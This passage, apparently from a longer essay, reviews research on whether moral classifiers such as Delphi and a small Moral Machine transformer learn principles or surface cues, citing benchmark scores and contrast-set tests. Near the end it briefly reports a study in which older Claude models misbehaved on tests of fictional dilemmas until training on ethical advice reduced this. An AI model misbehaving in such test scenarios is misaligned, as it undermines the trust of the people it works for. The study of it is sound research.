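The ETHICS benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests language models on five kinds of moral question. In one part, the model labels everyday actions right or wrong, and in another, on utilitarianism, it ranks two actions. The questions about justice, duties and virtue come in groups of four or five that differ only by small edits. A model gets credit only if it classifies the whole group correctly, so it gets none if it overlooks an edit that changes the answer. A model that classifies 84% of single cases correctly will get only about half of the groups of four right if its errors are independent, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

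Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used ETHICS to test Delphi, their own moral classifier. They built Delphi from Unicorn, a version of the general language model T5 that had received further training on common-sense questions. T5 has 11 billion adjustable weights. They trained Unicorn on 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). Delphi labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad.

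Comparing the three models shows what the training on moral judgments added. The researchers gave each model 100 training examples from each part of ETHICS. The table gives the percentage correct on the ordinary test, then on a harder one.

| Part of ETHICS | T5 | Unicorn | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 33.9 / 21.1 | 47.6 / 36.3 | 55.6 / 43.3 |
| Duties | 16.9 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 17.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 |
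| Virtue | 1.6 / 0.8 | 20.1 / 14.2 | 29.5 / 18.2 |
| Utilitarianism | 82.8 / 70.4 | 80.3 / 70.2 | 84.9 / 76.0 |
| Everyday morality | 69.9 / 55.4 | 72.8 / 57.9 | 81.0 / 69.0 |

Delphi gained most on duties, where it scored twice as high as Unicorn on the ordinary test. It had evidently learned something from the crowdworkers' judgments that carried over to questions in a different form. Its lead on everyday morality is weaker evidence of this, because its training had included the short cases from that part. Delphi still got at least one case wrong in half of the groups about duties. All three models are old and had very few examples to learn from, so these scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

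Delphi's best-known result is that its verdicts matched people's 92.8% of the time on new items from the collection it was trained on, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5% of the time. It may have scored lower partly because it was unfamiliar with how these crowdworkers used the labels.

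Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on a thousandth of the data, or roughly 1,700 judgments, and the rest added only about six percentage points. It probably got most of what it needed from Unicorn, the model it was built on, which had already learned from a great deal of text how people talk about killing, lying and helping. This suggests where Delphi's knowledge came from, but doesn't show whether that knowledge includes principles.

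The mix of training examples also mattered. Delphi scored 89.7% after training on a mixture of simple actions, such as "speaking", and actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". It scored 87.1% after training on simple actions alone, even though that set was seven times as large.

The researchers wrote 259 situations beyond the original collection by adding context to simple actions. Delphi labelled "skipping work" wrong, "skipping work when you are sick" okay, and "skipping work when you pretend to be sick" bad. Whenever added context shifted people's verdicts, it shifted Delphi's in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift also matched. This is the best evidence that Delphi responds to morally relevant facts. But a classifier could get the skipping-work examples right by using a principle about when people may miss work, or by learning that "sick"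 tends to excuse things and "pretend" tends to make them worse.

### Rewording the same case

Delphi does less well with changes that shouldn't affect its judgment. It accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 in the afternoon but called it rude at 12:30. It condemned torturing a cat "in secret" but accepted it "if others don't see it". It called killing a bear or a cute bear wrong, but misjudged killing an ugly bear.

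A strange answer can still be consistent. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* mocked Delphi for approving of spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objecting only at $15 billion. A person with a single spending limit would answer the same way, though most people would set the limit lower. The answers about the cat are worse, because the two phrases mean the same thing.

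Delphi's most notorious mistake was to call genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues observed that Delphi sometimes reverses a verdict when the description includes a harmless phrase that usually accompanies good actions. An adding classifier, like the one in the invented example about promises, makes this kind of error because it gives a phrase the same weight wherever it occurs. However, the genocide answer alone can't show whether Delphi gave jobs too much weight or genocide too little.

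The researchers also ran a large test of whether Delphi's answers changed with details that shouldn't matter. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.1% for descriptions of wealth or class and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have been about whether poor people actually enjoy these rights. That doesn't explain the remaining errors, some of which concerned homeless people.

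In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues added explicit rules to Delphi. The hybrid system breaks a case into parts, rewords it in several ways and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It also applies ten written principles, such as "do not kill", and then looks for the final verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Like the dual-mechanism account of the past tense, this system has rules alongside an associative network. The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged cases designed to trick Delphi, but reduced accuracy by 2.0% on ordinary ones. This suggests that Delphi alone did not apply such principles reliably, though some of the improvement may have come from asking Delphi about several versions of each case rather than from the written rules.

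### Whose judgments Delphi learned

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to the whole project. They pointed out that many of Delphi's verdicts are not moral. For example, it calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone allergic to soy, which is health advice. They also thought that a short phrase leaves out too much of a situation and may be ambiguous. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", one of Delphi's own examples, could mean that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim was holding it.

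Someone looking for a principle inside Delphi might find a single internal state that makes it answer "bad" to theft, rudeness and allergens such as soy milk. That state would be a common cause of many verdicts, but it would represent something much broader than moral wrongness.

Talat and colleagues objected mainly to averaging people's judgments. They argued that such a model at best reproduces the views its labelers held when they labeled the data, and that the majority can be wrong. Averaging can also hide the principles that individuals use. Suppose three people all think an action is wrong if it both breaks a promise and hurts somebody. The first thinks a particular action did both, the second that it only broke a promise, and the third that it only hurt somebody. Two of the three think it broke a promise and two think it hurt somebody, but only one thinks it was wrong. A classifier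 trained on the majority's answer to each question would learn verdicts that conflict with a principle all three accept.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes moral beliefs and does not prescribe what is right. In their terms, it predicts that "people think abandoning babies is bad". Talat and colleagues had already rejected this defence, because a system that answers "it's bad" is making a moral judgment whatever its designers intend. Their objection is right about how Delphi presents its answers. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the labels came mainly from educated, white Americans, and wrote that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

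This dispute is about how much authority Delphi's verdicts deserve. It leaves open whether Delphi has learned any principles, because a system that accurately imitates people who use principles might use them too. The children in Berko's study also learned the past tense from one community of speakers, and nobody took that as evidence that they had no rule.

### Edits that should reverse the verdict

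*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald 2024) tested a classifier with "contrast sets", test cases made by slightly changing existing ones. The original cases came from *Moral Stories*, a collection of short stories that each include a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and its consequences. The classifier got 99.6% of the original test cases right. Fitzgerald then edited stories in four ways.

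| What Fitzgerald changed | Should the verdict change? | Edited cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |
| The norm attached to the story | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Wording that praises or condemns the action | No | 328 | 71.7% |
| A fact about the case | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The classifier's perfect score for names and genders is not impressive, because it gave the wrong verdict on nearly half of the cases in which a fact that matters had changed. It had been right about almost all the original stories, so most of these errors must be cases in which its verdict should have changed but didn't. It did worst when Fitzgerald changed an object, with six right out of 23. In one of these edits, the cigarettes that a child gives to her classmates become candy cigarettes.

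The classifier also changed its verdicts when Fitzgerald added moral judgments to the stories. In a story where Sam shoots a man for taking a parking space, for example, Fitzgerald added "Sam behaves morally by". Accuracy was 77.1% with direct statements like this one and 59.4% with subtler hints, though some of those hints may also have changed the facts of the story. Fitzgerald considered this a partial success, since the classifier had at least connected its labels with the meaning of "moral". That may be so, but if the classifier had learned a principle about killing, its verdict shouldn't change because the narrator approves.

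Changing the written norm given to the classifier had very little effect on its verdicts, even when the new norm contradicted the old one. The classifier was therefore not using the norm as an explicit rule. De Sousa's cook, by contrast, makes a different dish if someone changes a line of the recipe.

These results come from one classifier, some of the groups are tiny, and one person made the edits and decided which ones should reverse the verdict. The stories also contain a good deal of text besides the action, and the classifier may have relied on any clues there that the edits left in place. In the original research on *Moral Stories*, accuracy was 84% with the action alone and 99% with the norm, situation and consequences added. Even so, a classifier that scores 99.6% but misses half of the reversals has probably learned much less about these actions than its score suggests.

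### Resemblance to the training cases

Fitzgerald's classifier may have kept so many of its old verdicts because the edited stories still resembled the originals. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models in general rely on resemblance to reach moral judgments. They trained two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on 10,000 situations. They then compared each new situation with a random sample of training situations, using the models' internal activity to measure similarity and giving more weight to training cases that the model had learned well. Finally, they checked whether the model was more inclined to give the new situation the verdicts of the training cases that ranked higher on this measure.

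This was true for at least 97% of new situations in both models and on both collections of cases. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models generalize by similarity, and that this limits what they can learn about morality.

The finding is weaker evidence for analogy than it sounds. A model with a principle against breaking promises would also give similar verdicts to similar cases, because most cases that resemble a broken promise involve one. Training also shapes the internal activity that Liu and colleagues used to measure similarity, so two cases may count as similar partly because the model judges them alike. Hofmann and colleagues' study of word endings was a better test because it compared an analogical model with a rule-based one, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

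They also studied a harder task, in which an older language model, BERT, had to name the moral value at stake. The labels came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few broad kinds, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both carry the label for authority, though they have almost nothing else in common. The researchers increased the training set from 1,000 cases to 210,000, but accuracy on new situations hardly improved. Accuracy kept rising on a comparable task, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling. The model may have been unable to find what moral cases with the same label had in common, or the labels may have been inconsistent, in which case more of them would not have helped.

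Moral classifiers can also fail when the subject changes. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio and colleagues (2023) developed Tomea, a method for comparing what a classifier learns from different domains, and applied it to 35,000 tweets from seven domains. Tomea estimates how much each word contributes to each moral label, then compares the resulting word lists between domains (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024, *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*). If a classifier relies on quite different words for "fairness" in two domains, what it learned in one may not help much in the other.

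Bulla and colleagues note that moral classifiers often do much worse outside the domain they were trained on. In their own experiment, however, classifiers trained on one part of a collection of 16,123 Reddit comments worked remarkably well on the other parts. All the comments came from one website, so the change of domain was probably smaller than in some earlier studies.

These experiments resemble the test with unfamiliar settings, but the classifiers detect which moral values a text expresses, not whether an action is right. A poor score in a new domain may reflect only unfamiliar vocabulary. Someone who has never followed baseball might have a sound principle about cheating but fail to recognize an accusation of cheating in a discussion of pine tar.

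### Inside a small model of trolley dilemmas

None of these studies changed a classifier's internal workings to test whether one state controls many verdicts. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, came closer with a transformer that has only about 104,000 weights. They trained it on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare.

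The model's input lists 23 types of character and circumstance for each group, including men, pregnant women, criminals and cats, with the number of each and the side they are on, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant facts in a description. The researchers chose this format because they believed that moral reasoning comes down to who is affected, how many there are and which group they belong to. As a result, the model couldn't discover that these facts matter or learn that anything outside the list does. Guarini's networks had the same limitation.

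The model predicted people's choices correctly in 77% of new dilemmas. A smaller version scored 76.5% and a larger one 77.5%. People disagree about these dilemmas, so no model could reach 100%, and 77% is hard to judge without knowing how often people agree with one another.

The order of the two groups shouldn't matter, but it affected the model's answers. Goel and colleagues corrected this by running each dilemma in both orders and averaging the results. If the model gives group B a 70% chance of being spared in one order and 60% in the other, the final answer is 65%. The averaging makes the finished system treat the two groups alike, which the network had not learned to do.

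The researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas to estimate how much each character influenced the choice, controlling for group size. A pregnant woman raised her group's chance of being spared by 12 percentage points, and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6 and a cat by 5. These figures describe the model's preferences well, but they come from varying the input, so they don't show how the model produces those preferences.

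Goel and colleagues then tried to locate the preferences inside the network. They measured how much the model's attention weights varied and how closely the weights tracked each preference. These weights control how much information passes from one part of the input to another. The preference against criminals appeared mostly in the first of the network's two layers, and the preference for humans over animals mostly in the second. The researchers described this as finding where the biases are, but the measure is a correlation. As with decoding, the information may be present without affecting the choice.

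They suggested that one could remove the bias against criminals by altering a single component of the first layer. This would test whether the bias has a common cause across dilemmas. If the alteration removed the preference in every dilemma with a criminal and left the other preferences alone, the component would be a good candidate for an implicit rule about criminals. It would also be where the bias is located, since a rule does not have to be a good one to meet Davies's definition.

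Another of their methods estimates how relevant each part of the input was to a particular choice. In a dilemma between three men and three criminals, "criminal" had a relevance of 0.27 and "man" only 0.01. Male and female doctors had 0.03 each, although there were no doctors in the dilemma, so such scores are evidently a rough guide.

The researchers did make one intervention inside the network. They gave every character a weight, based on the model's own choices, and calculated a score for each group:

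score = Σ (number of each character × that character's weight)

This is the strong version of a contributory principle, because each character always counts by the same amount. The model chose the group with the higher score 92.1% of the time, while always choosing the more common side would have done so 77.7% of the time. Goel and colleagues then searched part of the second layer for neurons involved in this calculation and found 45 out of 256. Removing them lowered the model's rate to 90.8%.

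Removing the 45 neurons eliminated only about 8% of the model's advantage over chance. They do contribute something, because removing 45 random neurons made almost no difference. The model's choices fit the principle fairly closely, but nobody has found the part of the network that carries it out. The computation may be spread over many neurons, or other neurons may take over when these 45 are removed.

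Goel and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Schacht and Lanquillon that identified "moral neurons" in large language models, which become active in response to ethical material. This activity shows that a model distinguishes moral content from other content, but not that the neurons represent a moral principle.

### Training on cases or on reasons

People who teach children about morality give reasons as well as verdicts, and some researchers have tried the same with language models. Liu and colleagues trained models to give a verdict directly, to name the moral foundation first, or to state a rule of thumb first, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs".

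Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, measured how many words it shared with a human's answer. On one collection of cases, Mistral's score rose from 0.23 to 0.46 whether it named the foundation or stated a rule of thumb. On the other, naming the foundation raised the score from 0.07 to 0.31, but stating a rule of thumb lowered it slightly, to 0.06. So the rule of thumb, the nearest thing here to a moral principle, helped in only one of the two collections. Shared words are also a poor measure of a verdict, because "you should" and "you shouldn't" share a word but have opposite meanings.

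Another promising effect of naming the foundation was that the training cases that best supported a new verdict were less similar to the new case than before. But if the model had begun to sort cases by moral foundation, those supporting cases should also have shared the new case's foundation more often, and in most comparisons they did not.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared kinds of training in older versions of Anthropic's Claude. It studied how a conversational model behaves, rather than how a classifier labels other people's actions. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of its conduct improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked much better, and reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and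 why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

Training on similar cases had the effect we would expect if the model had learned the features of one test. Training on advice had a wider effect. This is better evidence of general learning than a high score on new cases of a familiar kind, because helping somebody else with a dilemma is superficially quite unlike facing one. It is still unclear how much of the effect came from the reasons. The advice may also have covered a wider range of situations, and in the experiments on "jump twice" and similar commands, wider practice was enough to make networks generalize. To separate the two explanations, one could train two models on the same varied dilemmas and give the reasons to only one of them.
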